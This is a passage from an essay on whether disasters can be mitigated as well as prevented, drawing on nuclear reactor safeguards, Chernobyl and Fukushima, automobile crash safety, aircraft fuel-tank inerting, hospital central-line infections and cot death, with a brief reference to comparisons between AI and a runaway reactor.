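A *filtered vent* releases steam, hydrogen and other gases from the containment building, which may crack or leak if the pressure builds up. Operators open a valve, or a disc bursts by itself at a set pressure. In the most common design, the gas bubbles through a tank of treated water, which traps most of the radioactive particles and much of the iodine. It then passes through another filter and leaves through a stack. The pressure falls and the building survives, although some radioactive gases such as xenon still escape. Sweden installed its first filtered vent in 1985 and had fitted them to all its reactors by the end of the decade. *Benefits and Uses of the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Project* (Leggett, 2020) notes that the NRC later studied filters for American reactors of the Fukushima type.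 The NRC required only stronger vents.

A *core catcher* contains molten fuel that has burned through the reactor vessel. The melt drops into a chamber and mixes with concrete or metal oxides, which dilute it and make it easier to cool. In the French-German EPR reactor, it then spreads across a wide floor, because a thin layer loses heat faster than a deep pool. Water cools it from below and above until it solidifies. The Tianwan plant in China opened in 2007 with a Russian core catcher, about forty years after Westinghouse proposed one for Indian Point.

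*In-vessel retention* keeps the melt inside the reactor vessel by cooling the steel from outside. Operators first lower the pressure in the reactor, so that the weakened vessel has less pressure to withstand, and then flood the space around the vessel. Heat passes through the steel and boils the water. The steam rises, condenses higher up in the building and runs back down. The inner surface of the vessel may melt while the outer part stays cool enough to carry the load. The method can fail if too much heat reaches one spot, because a film of steam then separates the water from the steel and the steel overheats. Large reactors have less margin because they produce more heat. Finland adopted the method at its existing Loviisa plant, and Westinghouse built it into its AP1000 design.

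No accident has yet tested any of the three. The evidence for them comes from experiments and calculations, with some indirect support for in-vessel retention from Three Mile Island. They still answer the question the ACRS raised in 1966, and none depended on a discovery that nobody could have looked for then.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran out of control during a test. Its design allowed power to rise as cooling water turned to steam, and the tips of its control rods briefly sped up the reaction when they entered the core. Power surged within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, and explosions tore open the reactor, which had no full containment building. Yudkowsky and Soares have this sort of runaway in mind when they compare AI to a reactor. Decay heat, by contrast, usually takes hours to melt a core.

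People could still have reduced the harm afterwards. Soviet authorities took about 36 hours to start evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat, and many children went on drinking milk that contained radioactive iodine. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or teenagers, and the milk probably caused many of them. Quick warnings not to drink it would have prevented many of these cancers, even while the reactor was still burning.

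At Fukushima in Japan, the reactors did have containment, and they shut down properly after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami more than 14 metres high reached the site, about 8 metres higher than its defences could handle, and cut off almost all electrical power. According to the NRC, steam-driven pumps kept cooling one reactor for about 70 hours and another for 21, far longer than their designers had planned. But help did not arrive in time, and three cores melted.

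High pressure probably pushed hydrogen out through the seals at the top of the containment structures. The hydrogen collected in the surrounding buildings and exploded. Workers had spent hours connecting a temporary power supply to a pump at Unit 2. Minutes after they finished, Unit 1 exploded and wrecked the cables. A single wave had already disabled many safeguards at once, as Epler feared.

The pumps gave people nearby extra hours to leave, and United Nations scientists have found no harm to residents' health that they can attribute to the radiation. But the evacuation was itself dangerous, and any assessment of it has to include the deaths it caused. Fukushima Prefecture has linked more than 2,000 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, many of them among elderly people and patients whom the authorities moved in a hurry.

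### How many people would a meltdown kill?

In 1982 a study for the NRC estimated what would happen if a reactor lost all its safety systems and its containment failed after an hour and a half. It predicted 92 early deaths from radiation at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and 45 at the Surry plant in Virginia. Thirty years later the NRC studied severe accidents at the same two plants and predicted essentially no early deaths.

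| | Worst release in the 1982 study | 2012 study, without the emergency equipment added after 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of release | 1.5 hours | 3.5 to 45 hours |
| Share of iodine released | 45% | usually 1–2%, at most 16% |
| Share of caesium released | 67% | about 2% or less |
| Early deaths, Peach Bottom | 92 | essentially 0 |
| Early deaths, Surry | 45 | essentially 0 |
| Risk of fatal cancer within 10 miles, Peach Bottom* | 3,300 per million | 210 per million |
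| Risk of fatal cancer within 50 miles, Peach Bottom* | 460 per million | 190 per million |

*These figures assume that the accident happens. The NRC calculated those in the left-hand column by running the 1982 release through its 2012 models. Those in the right-hand column are for the accident with the largest release at Peach Bottom.

Not all of this is due to mitigation. The NRC gives three reasons for the slower, smaller releases: a better understanding of how cores melt, more realistic modelling of the plants, and a focus on likelier accidents. The third reason means the two studies examined different events. Evacuation does affect the result, because people have time to leave before a late release reaches them. But the portable pumps and generators that the NRC required after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 played no part in the fall in early deaths, because the analysts left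 them out of these calculations.

The NRC modeled each accident again to find out what that equipment could do. Its public summary, *Modeling Potential Reactor Accident Consequences*, explains that the second run assumed the crews would use the equipment successfully. The core then escaped damage in all but two scenarios, both at Surry. In one of these, containment failed after 66 hours instead of 25. The analysts did not estimate how likely the crews were to succeed. They also assumed that outside help would control any release within about two days, which did not happen at Fukushima.

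Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, attacked an early draft of the study in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident* (2011). He pointed out that the average cancer risk within 50 miles of Peach Bottom was only about three times lower than with the worst 1982 release, a difference he thought meant little in such uncertain calculations. He estimated that one of the accidents would cause 880 cancer deaths among the 5.5 million people living in that area. He also objected that the NRC had not re-run the worst accident from 1982, and that it averaged over many weather conditions although bad weather could make the toll ten times higher.

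The final report largely supports his point about cancer. For Peach Bottom, the 2012 estimate of cancer risk is about 16 times lower within 10 miles but only 2.4 times lower within 50. The material spreads further in the newer models, so more people receive small doses. Leggett reports that later NRC work, including a study of a third plant, supported the original results. But this work also covered only selected accidents, so it could not fully resolve Lyman's complaint about the one left out. The finding on early deaths seems fairly solid for the accidents the NRC modelled, while the improvement in cancer risk over a wide area is modest. In the most likely accident at Peach Bottom, 99% of the cancer risk to people living within 10 miles came from returning to lightly contaminated homes, so officials could reduce some of the remaining risk by keeping them away for longer.

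### Are such accidents inevitable?

Drawing on the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex he meant that small faults can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot detect. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other so quickly and with so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong.

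Perrow doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest, as the loose zirconium did at the Fermi reactor. He also doubted that better management would. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and he thought no organisation could do both well. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

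Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. Their best-known example is the aircraft carrier, where jets land every minute or so on a short, crowded deck. They found that routine work followed a strict hierarchy, but that in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Constant training and quick reporting of small mistakes also helped. If they were right, an organisation can have both discipline and improvisation by switching between them.

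Critics of this *high-reliability* school noted that its researchers mostly studied organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether failed ones had the same habits. When the political scientist Scott Sagan examined near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he found more support for Perrow's theory than for theirs. But Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so a long period without accidents can never count against the claim that one is "inevitable".

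Perrow was right that there would be more meltdowns. Five large power reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Reactors worldwide have run for very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. AEC staff had once aimed for no more than one major accident per million. The United States has had no core melt at a commercial plant since 1979. That fits the high-reliability view but is weak evidence for it, because at the world rate one would expect only about one melt in that time.

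Both sides can cite Fukushima as evidence. In 2011 Perrow called it the kind of cascading disaster he had predicted. But a better organisation might have prevented the accident, since the plant's owner had calculated three years earlier that a wave of more than 15 metres could strike the site and had not raised its defences. Perrow would reply that organisations under commercial pressure predictably ignore some warnings.

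But his theory is mainly about prevention. Three Mile Island was his leading example of an accident that no one could have ruled out, and it did almost no harm to anyone outside the plant.

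## Could engineers cut deaths from crashes and fuel-tank explosions?

Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to count the lives a safeguard saves, but car crashes happen every day, so the effects of a safety measure show up much sooner. In the mid-twentieth century, American carmakers and safety officials put most of their effort into preventing crashes and paid much less attention to what happened to people inside the cars that crashed.

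### "Defeatism and wishful thinking"

Road safety campaigns in the mid-1960s used the slogan "three E's", for enforcement, education and engineering. The lawyer Ralph Nader complained in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that enforcement and education were aimed at the motorist and engineering at the highway, which left out the car. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), a history of federal road safety policy, retells much of his case and the replies to it.

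John F. Gordon, the president of General Motors, gave the best-documented statement of the industry's view in a speech to the National Safety Congress on 17 October 1961. He attacked "amateur engineers" who thought that cars could be made almost crashproof and that the government should regulate their design. In Nader's quotation, he called this "wholly unrealistic". He described the idea of giving up on teaching drivers and instead designing cars to make collisions harmless as "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking". *Design*, a TIME news report from the following week, reports that Gordon called it "completely unrealistic" even to talk about a foolproof car, so Nader is not the only source for the gist of his remarks.

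Gordon claimed only that better design could not make crashes harmless. This is true, but he treated it as a reason to dismiss the whole approach. Some critics had given him reason to make the point. Nader (1958), in *The American Automobile Designed for Death?*, described an experimental car whose occupants could supposedly survive a 50 mph head-on collision with only minor scratches. But in the same article he estimated that better design would likely save 20,000 to 30,000 of the about 40,000 lives lost each year, so even he expected many deaths to remain.

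In 1961 the Commerce Department opposed a bill to set standards for brake fluid, and the congressman behind the bill complained that the department kept recommending against "a very small step". Howard Pyle of the National Safety Council told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that he saw no need for more legislation on vehicle design. His council denied blaming drivers and pointed out that a conference it sponsored in 1924 had made 26 recommendations on designing safer vehicles. Not all experts had dismissed safer cars, but many thought other measures would achieve more.

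General Motors itself had evidence against relying on good driving. On the private roads of its proving ground, even selected and trained drivers left the road about once every 240,000 miles, so the company's engineers removed trees and other solid objects near the road and flattened the slopes. Over more than 80 million miles of driving after that, no one was injured when a car ran off the road. But this mitigation applied to roadsides, which taxpayers usually paid for.

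### How people survive long falls

The case for safer cars began with aircraft. Hugh De Haven was training as a pilot in Canada's Royal Flying Corps in 1917 when another plane collided with his, and he was the only survivor. Most people then believed that surviving an air crash was purely a matter of luck, according to *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (Ramsey, 2015). De Haven suspected that the cockpit's layout played a part. He later dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, studied head injuries in hospital patients, and collected newspaper reports of people who had survived falls from great heights.

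He published his analysis of eight falls in 1942. Weird Universe's *Longest fall without a parachute* (2021) reproduces a Newsweek summary of his cases. In one, a woman fell 55 feet and landed on her side and back in packed garden soil at 37 mph. Her body made a hollow four inches deep, and she got up and said she was not hurt.

We can work out roughly what she went through. If something slows down steadily from speed *v* to a stop over a distance *d*, its deceleration is:

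*a* = *v*² / 2*d*

Her speed was about 16.5 metres per second and the hollow was about 0.10 metres deep. This gives 16.5² / 0.20, or about 1,360 metres per second squared, which is nearly 140 times the acceleration due to gravity (140 *g*). The stop took about a hundredth of a second. If she had landed on concrete and stopped within one centimetre, the figure would have been ten times higher, at about 1,400 *g*. In a car whose front crumples by 60 centimetres, with a belt holding her to the seat, it would be about 23 *g*. (These are averages, and the peak force in a real impact is higher.)

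Doubling the stopping distance halves the average force. Spreading the force over more of the body also helps, because the same force exerts more pressure on a smaller area. The woman landed flat, whereas a driver's chest might hit the hub of a steering wheel. In *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, Nader quotes De Haven's estimate that hitting a surface at 50 mph puts less force on the head than slipping on ice, provided the surface gives way by five or six inches.

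De Haven concluded that the body can briefly withstand about 200 *g* when the force acts across it rather than along its length. He wanted to know what a body could withstand, and even one survivor helps answer that, although studying only survivors is a poor way to estimate the chances of surviving a fall. His cases showed that many fatal crashes involved forces that people could survive if applied more gently.

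In 1941 New York's chief medical examiner argued that nobody could generalise about injuries from one person to another, because no two people were alike. De Haven's group at Cornell University's medical college responded by collecting crash reports in a standard form and looking for patterns. The group developed padded dashboards, better harnesses and seats that absorbed force, and researchers at Cornell later applied the same methods to cars.

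### Before, during and after the crash

William Haddon, a public health doctor, became the first head of the new federal road safety agency in 1966. He credited De Haven with seeing that people could prevent injuries even where they could not prevent the crash. In a talk a year or so later, Haddon, in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, divided the subject into three phases:

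- **Pre-crash:** whatever makes a crash more likely, such as drink, worn-out brakes or a badly marked road.
- **Crash:** whatever decides how badly people are hurt once a crash has begun, such as doors that fly open or a steering column pointed at the driver's chest.
- **Post-crash:** whatever decides whether the injured survive, such as leaking fuel or a slow ambulance.

Each cause has its own possible remedy, so a seat belt or a trained ambulance crew can still help when nobody has stopped a drunk driver. Haddon thought the post-crash phase offered large, neglected gains. He cited a survey of 133 cities and towns in which fewer than 60% specified what first-aid equipment an ambulance had to carry.

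He also estimated that at least one car in five would at some point be in a crash that injured someone against its interior, which was too many for a manufacturer to treat such crashes as freak events. This was his answer to people who said that cars did not need to be designed for crashes because they were not supposed to crash.

Some of his early figures were too hopeful. He reported preliminary research suggesting that steering columns designed to collapse in a crash were reducing drivers' injuries and deaths by 70 to 80%. A federal evaluation in 1981 found that they reduced a driver's risk of dying in a frontal crash by about 12%, which was still a worthwhile gain from one part.

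Nader similarly told the Senate in 1966 that engineers could interrupt the sequence of events leading to an injury before anyone fully understood its causes. Collapsible steering columns, for example, help whether the driver was drunk, tired or looking out of the window. This suggests that people can do a lot about a danger before they understand it, at least when they know how it causes harm.

The government acted after a scandal. In March 1966 newspapers reported that General Motors had hired private investigators to look into Nader's life, and the company's president apologised to a Senate subcommittee on national television. Congress passed two safety acts that September. The carmakers had at first opposed any bill, but ended up asking for mandatory standards that they could help to write.

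### What happened to the death rate

The first standards applied to cars made from 1968 onward. The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration up to 1972 and then from *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by the transport research group TRIP, which uses federal data.

| Year | US road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40,804 | 5.3 |
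| 1964 | 47,700 | 5.6 |
| 1972 | 54,589 | 4.3 |
| 2015 | 35,484 | 1.15 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The rate fell by about 80% between 1964 and 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 1.02, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the successor to Haddon's agency. The first half of a year tends to be safer than the second, so the better comparison is with the same months of 2025, when the rate was 1.05.

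Safer cars do not explain all of this decline. By Nader's figures, the rate had already fallen from 11.4 in 1940 to 5.2 in 1962, when there were no federal standards for car design. Nader called that progress an illusion, because Americans were driving more and were about as likely as before to die on the road each year. Deaths per 100,000 people were 26.1 in 1940 and 24.9 in 1964. By 2025 they had fallen to roughly 11, so there was later progress on his preferred measure too.

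The sharpest early drop in deaths also had little to do with design. When Congress debated the 1966 acts, President Lyndon Johnson warned that deaths could reach 100,000 a year by 1975. There were less than half that many in 1974, at 45,196, but the total had fallen from 54,052 in 1973, after an oil embargo and a new 55 mph speed limit.

To isolate the effect of the vehicles, NHTSA estimates how much each technology reduces the risk of death and then calculates how many more people would have died without it. According to its newest estimate, in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, these technologies prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. Since 36,355 people died that year, the estimate implies that the toll would have been more than twice as high without them. NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has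 Improved Over Decades* separately estimated that an occupant's risk of death was 56% lower in an average 2012 vehicle than in an average vehicle of the late 1950s.

These estimates come from the agency that writes the standards, and nobody can directly count deaths that did not happen. The announcement also credits the standards for technology that carmakers sometimes fitted voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), the federal study behind the cost figures, attributes 63% of the net benefits to the legal requirements and the rest to voluntary adoption. Some of the technology, such as better brakes and electronic stability control, prevents crashes instead of making them less deadly.

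Even so, the estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous margin for design to make little difference. The cost objection is also weak. Simons and colleagues estimate that the total cost over 52 years was about $1 trillion and the benefits were $17.3 trillion. Most of those benefits depend on the value they place on life and health, but the savings in economic losses alone, such as medical bills and lost work, come to $3.7 trillion, more than three times the cost.

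In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers took more risks when their cars felt safer, so the lives saved inside cars were offset by deaths among pedestrians and others. Later research on seat belts has mostly found this effect to be small. For example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat-belt laws reduced deaths among people in cars without noticeably increasing deaths among everyone else.

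### Did America neglect the driver?

Leonard Evans, a physicist who spent over thirty years at General Motors, accepted that better vehicles save lives but thought that the United States had become too attached to them. In his book *Traffic Safety* (2004) he compared the change in road deaths between 1979 and 2002 in four countries:

- United States: down 16%
- Great Britain: down 46%
- Canada: down 50%
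- Australia: down 51%

Evans calculated that more than 200,000 Americans died in those years who would have lived if the country had kept pace with the others. All four countries had access to similar vehicle technology, so he looked to driver behavior for the explanation. Australia had made wearing seat belts compulsory in the early 1970s and later introduced large-scale random breath testing, while no American state required adults to wear belts until the end of 1984. He blamed Nader and his allies for persuading Americans that safety was mainly the manufacturers' job.

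The comparison is imperfect because total deaths depend on how much people drive, and American traffic grew quickly over the period. The countries also differ in their roads, cities and vehicle sizes. But the gap remains after adjusting for distance driven. Great Britain had about 0.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, less than half the American rate in 2025.

Evidence from the pandemic also supports Evans. Between 2019 and 2020, American traffic fell by 11% while road deaths rose by 7%. The cars on the road had hardly changed in a year, so the most likely explanation is that people drove more dangerously on emptier roads.

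Seat belts make it hard to separate the two approaches. In an earlier federal estimate of lives saved by vehicle technology, belts accounted for more than half, but they protect only people who wear them. The National Safety Council raised this problem in 1966, when it criticised Nader for neglecting whether people would wear belts. Simons and colleagues find that the benefit from technology that had been in cars since the 1960s grew partly because more people wore belts.

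Gordon was right that driver behaviour mattered, but he was wrong to regard crash protection as a distraction from it, and the countries that did best worked on both.

### The fuel tank of TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre tank, between the wings. The tank was almost empty, and air-conditioning equipment underneath had heated the little fuel that remained. The investigators never established for certain what ignited the vapour, but they thought it most likely that a short circuit outside the tank had sent too much voltage into the fuel-gauge wiring.

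Until then, aircraft designers had assumed that the vapour in a fuel tank could be flammable at any time and had tried to eliminate every possible spark. This strategy was pure prevention, like relying on emergency cooling to keep a reactor core from melting. An alternative was *inerting*, which means replacing some of the oxygen in the tank with nitrogen. Air is about 21% oxygen, and with too little oxygen the vapour cannot explode even if there is a spark.

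This was known to be possible, because some military aircraft already did it and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had flown an airliner with a nitrogen system in the early 1970s. After the accident, the FAA twice asked its rulemaking advisory committee, which includes airlines and manufacturers, whether passenger jets should have inerting. In 1998 the committee's experts judged the available systems impractical for airliners because of their weight and cost. A second group reported in 2001 that inerting would make aircraft safer, but it found no design whose benefits reasonably balanced its costs and recommended more research.

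The committee claimed that the remedy was possible but not worth the cost. It was judging particular designs at particular prices, and it did not rule out that someone could find a better design.

Engineers at the FAA's research centre in New Jersey found one within about two years, largely by working out how much oxygen a tank could safely contain. Military designers had aimed for about 9%, because their tanks had to survive enemy gunfire, and the 2001 group had assumed 10%. The FAA's tests showed that lowering oxygen to 12% was enough to prevent an explosion at low altitude, and that slightly more was safe at high altitude.

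This slight difference allowed a much smaller system. Jet engines already supply compressed air to the cabin. The FAA's engineers sent some of that air through a bundle of hollow fibres, whose walls let oxygen escape faster than nitrogen. The remaining gas, mostly nitrogen, flowed into the tank. The system had almost no moving parts and needed no compressor of its own.

The oxygen level in the tank is hardest to keep low during descent, because the rising outside pressure pushes fresh air in through the vents. The engineers therefore ran the system in two modes. It produced a small flow of very pure nitrogen during climb and cruise, then a larger flow of less pure gas during descent that was still pure enough to keep the average oxygen level down.

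They also stopped insisting that the tank be inert at all times. The system had no full backup, and an airline could keep flying the plane for a few days after the system broke down. This was acceptable because the FAA had separately tightened its rules against sparks in 2001. An explosion would require a spark to occur despite those precautions, during one of the short periods when the tank was flammable. Boeing and Airbus aircraft carried versions of the system on test flights in 2003.

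The FAA issued its final rule in July 2008. Broadly, it required that the riskiest tanks on passenger jets either contain flammable vapour no more than 3% of the time, on average across a fleet, or have a way to prevent catastrophic damage if the vapour ignited. The 1998 group had estimated that tanks with a heat source underneath were flammable about 30% of the time. The rule did not require airlines or manufacturers to use nitrogen. It covered new aircraft and more than 2,000 existing ones, which airlines had about nine years to modify.

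Even with the new design, the FAA expected the rule to cost about $1 billion, which was far less than the systems the committee had considered but more than the FAA's central estimate of the benefits. The agency adopted the rule anyway because it thought the chance of another disaster was too high to accept. The benefits are hard to estimate because fuel-tank explosions are rare. Only three destroyed passenger jets between 1990 and 2001, at Manila, off Long Island and at Bangkok, so even a long period without another would be weak evidence of how many the nitrogen had prevented. The best evidence that the nitrogen works comes from explosion tests on the ground and from oxygen levels that engineers measured in flight.

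## Were hospital infections and cot deaths unavoidable?

Engineers could work out how a steering column or a tank of fuel vapour killed people, but doctors have faced deaths that they could not trace to a particular fault. In intensive care, many doctors came to accept bloodstream infections as a consequence of keeping very sick people alive, and parents whose babies died in their cots were told that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. In both cases the remedy prevented individual infections or deaths, but people disputed how far anyone could reduce the total.

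### An "irreducible minimum" of infection

A *central line* is a thin tube that a doctor threads through a large vein until its tip lies at or near the heart. Staff use it to give drugs and fluids and to monitor the patient. It may stay in for days, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. Patients in American intensive care units spend about 15 million days a year with a central line in place and get about 80,000 bloodstream infections from them, according to the CDC's *Guidelines for the Prevention of Intravascular Catheter-Related Infections* (2011). (The CDC, or Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is the national public health agency.)

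Deaths from the infection are harder to count, because these patients may die instead from the illness that put them in intensive care. Researchers often cite up to 28,000 deaths a year, but that figure is based on the infection killing 35% of those who get it, the top of a range that starts at zero.

In 1985 British and American specialists met in Arizona to discuss whether hospital infections had an "irreducible minimum". One of them, Graham Ayliffe, a microbiologist from Birmingham, England, thought that hospitals could almost eliminate the spread of infection between patients by keeping them in plastic isolators. In *Nosocomial Infection* (1986; "nosocomial" means acquired in hospital), he wrote that they could also reduce infections from patients' own bacteria with more antimicrobial drugs and perhaps vaccines. But he judged that doing this for everyone would be "impractical and too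 expensive", and warned that drug-resistant microbes might replace the normal ones. The meeting's chairmen, Schaffner and Shanson, were more hopeful. In *The Irreducible Minimum* (1986), they wrote that hospitals had not yet reached the minimum and described a mood of "tenacious optimism".

In 2000, the National Audit Office's *The Management and Control of Hospital Acquired Infection in Acute NHS Trusts in England* still said that there would "inevitably be an irreducible minimum". The office, which checks how the British government spends money, had surveyed hospital infection teams, who thought on average that they could cut infections by 15%. A government working group had put the figure at about 30% in 1995.

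American estimates were a little higher. In 1992 the CDC wrote that hospitals could have prevented about a third of their infections, although in 1976 they were preventing about 6%. According to *The hospital epidemiologist in US hospitals, 1976-1977*, the heads of infection programmes thought on average that about half of infections were preventable. Those who had been in the job longer tended to give lower estimates.

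So these experts thought some of the harm could be prevented, but they disagreed about how much, and most thought that at least half would remain. Stronger fatalism appears mostly in its critics' accounts. For example, the trade article *Studies dash dogma of inevitable health care-associated infections* quotes a 2006 editorial by David Nash, who complained that many people in health care saw infections as "simply a risk of doing business". The catheter specialist Dennis Maki did call the higher risk of infection "the price we pay" for intensive care, according to *Paradigm shift*, but he was arguing for new methods of infection control at the time.

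### Soap, drapes and a checklist

Some of the methods that worked were already familiar. Medical students had long learned to keep everything sterile when inserting a line, and by 1994 there was good evidence that this mattered. An editorial that year, *Yes, Virginia, aseptic technique is very important*, cited two randomised trials in which trained specialist teams greatly reduced infections from intravenous catheters. The difficulty was getting busy doctors to take every precaution every time.

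*Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) describes how Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore reduced these infections in one surgical unit. Doctors there had to collect their equipment from eight places, so the hospital put it all on one cart. Later, nurses spent two weeks discreetly watching doctors insert and replace catheters. Even with the cart, the doctors followed all the guidelines in only 62% of procedures. The hospital then told nurses to go through a checklist and, except in an emergency, to stop any doctor who missed a step. In the first month, nurses intervened in 12 of 38 procedures. The unit's infection rate fell from 11.3 per 1,000 days of catheter use at the start of 1998 to zero in the last three months of 2002.

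Peter Pronovost, one of the Hopkins doctors, helped to take the approach to Michigan, where the Keystone project began in October 2003. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, report results from 103 intensive care units. The project promoted five practices:

- washing hands;
- using full sterile barriers, such as a gown, a mask and a large drape over the patient;
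- cleaning the skin with an antiseptic called chlorhexidine;
- avoiding the vein in the groin where possible;
- removing lines that the patient no longer needs.

It also tried to change how people worked together. Each unit chose at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the effort. Staff set daily goals for each patient, discussed every day whether to take lines out, and received regular reports of their own infection rates. As at Hopkins, they could stop a colleague who skipped a precaution. The organisers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, because only 19% of the hospitals included it in their central-line kits.

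Within three months, the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days to zero, meaning that at least half of the units had no infections in that quarter. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Simple averages can exaggerate the change, because one infection in a small unit produces a very high rate. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals, the reduction was 66%, still about twice what the CDC had thought possible for hospital infections in general.

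The project needed no expensive technology, although hospitals had to release staff to run it. Ayliffe had considered isolators and vaccines and found them too expensive, but the Michigan hospitals greatly reduced central-line infections by taking ordinary precautions reliably. However, Ayliffe was writing about all hospital infections, and central lines cause only some of them. The Michigan results refute the idea that most central-line infections were unavoidable, but they are weaker evidence about other hospital infections.

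The improvement lasted. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010) followed 90 of the units for three years and found a mean rate of 1.1. Rates kept falling until 2013, according to *Sustaining reductions in central line-associated bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Watson and Goeschel, 2016).

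### Would infections have fallen anyway?

The Keystone project had no control group because every unit wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. Nearly half of the units supplied no figures from before they began, and nobody checked how often staff followed the five practices. In the earlier Hopkins study, infections also fell from 5.7 to 1.6 per 1,000 catheter days in a comparison unit that received only the training. Infections in Michigan might also have fallen without the full project.

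Marsteller, Sexton and colleagues (2012) tested this more directly in a later trial, *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line-associated bloodstream infections*. They randomly assigned 35 hospitals to start the programme either in March 2007 or seven months later. By the last three months of 2007, the infection rate had fallen from 4.48 to 1.33 in the early group, but only from 2.71 to 2.16 in the late group. Both rates fell below 1 after the late group had also adopted the programme. This is good evidence that the programme reduced infections. The size of the effect is less certain, because the trial was small and the early group's higher starting rate gave it more room to improve.

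England's results were harder to interpret. Between 2009 and 2011, more than 200 intensive care units joined the Matching Michigan programme, and the rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48, close to what Michigan had achieved. But the units joined in stages, and those still waiting for training improved as fast as those already trained. Infections that patients picked up outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace.

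For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues sent observers into 17 of the participating units. Only one unit changed its practices and culture in response to the programme. Five stepped up work they were already doing, and 11 changed little. The health service had been promoting much the same precautions since 2007, and some staff saw the programme as one more order from above. The programme also lacked the regular workshops that had brought the Michigan teams together.

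These results weaken the case for the programme, but they also count against the view that the infections were inevitable. Whatever the cause, the English rate fell by 60%, unless hospitals became less willing to report infections. Reduced reporting probably explains some of the fall at most, because MRSA bloodstream infections, which English hospitals had to report by law, also fell, by roughly half, over a similar period.

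Central-line infections were also falling across the United States. The CDC estimated in 2011 that the number in intensive care had dropped from 43,000 in 2001 to 18,000 in 2009. (Its 2001 figure is much lower than the 80,000 above because the estimates use different methods.) By then the government was paying for a national version of Keystone. *Eliminating central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Berenholtz, Lubomski and colleagues, 2014) evaluated the national program and reported that the rate fell from 1.96 to 1.15 in participating units.

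The COVID-19 pandemic then reversed years of progress. Central-line infections in American hospitals rose by about 24% in 2020 and another 7% in 2021, relative to the number the CDC would have predicted from the patients and the use of lines. The precautions still worked, but hospitals were full of very sick patients who needed lines for longer, and overstretched staff had less time to take the precautions with each of them. The rate then fell by 9% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, returning it to roughly its 2019 level.

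The effect on deaths is less clear than on infections. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a study in which deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan than in the surrounding region, but the difference in deaths within 30 days of admission was not significant.

### What parents were told about cot death

*Sudden infant death syndrome* (SIDS), or cot death, is the sudden death of a baby under one year old that remains unexplained after an autopsy, an examination of the scene and a review of the baby's medical history. Scientists adopted the name in 1969. In the following years, American leaflets for bereaved parents commonly said that nobody, not even a doctor, could predict or prevent SIDS.

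The message was partly meant as a kindness, because parents blamed themselves and sometimes faced suspicion from the police. Its wording was copied from leaflet to leaflet, so it is harder to attribute to a named expert than Gordon's speech about crashproof cars. It also combined the true claim that doctors could not tell which apparently healthy baby would die with the claim that they could not reduce the number of deaths, which did not follow.

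Duncan and Byard's *SIDS Sudden Infant and Early Childhood Death* (2018) traces the evidence about sleeping position back to 1944, when a New York study found that 68% of young infants who had died of accidental suffocation were lying face down. In 1965 British researchers published the first case-control study to link sleeping face down to cot death.

A *case-control study* compares the histories of people who suffered some harm (the cases) with those of similar people who did not (the controls). If 75 of 100 babies who died had been lying face down, compared with 50 of 100 living babies of the same age, the odds of lying face down are 3 to 1 among the dead babies and 1 to 1 among the living ones, so the *odds ratio* is 3. When the harm is rare, an odds ratio of 3 means that babies lying face down have about three times the risk. This does not prove that the position causes the deaths, since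 families who put babies face down might differ in other ways, such as how much they smoke. Researchers therefore adjust for the differences they know about. Later studies that made such adjustments found odds ratios for face-down sleeping between 2.3 and 13.1.

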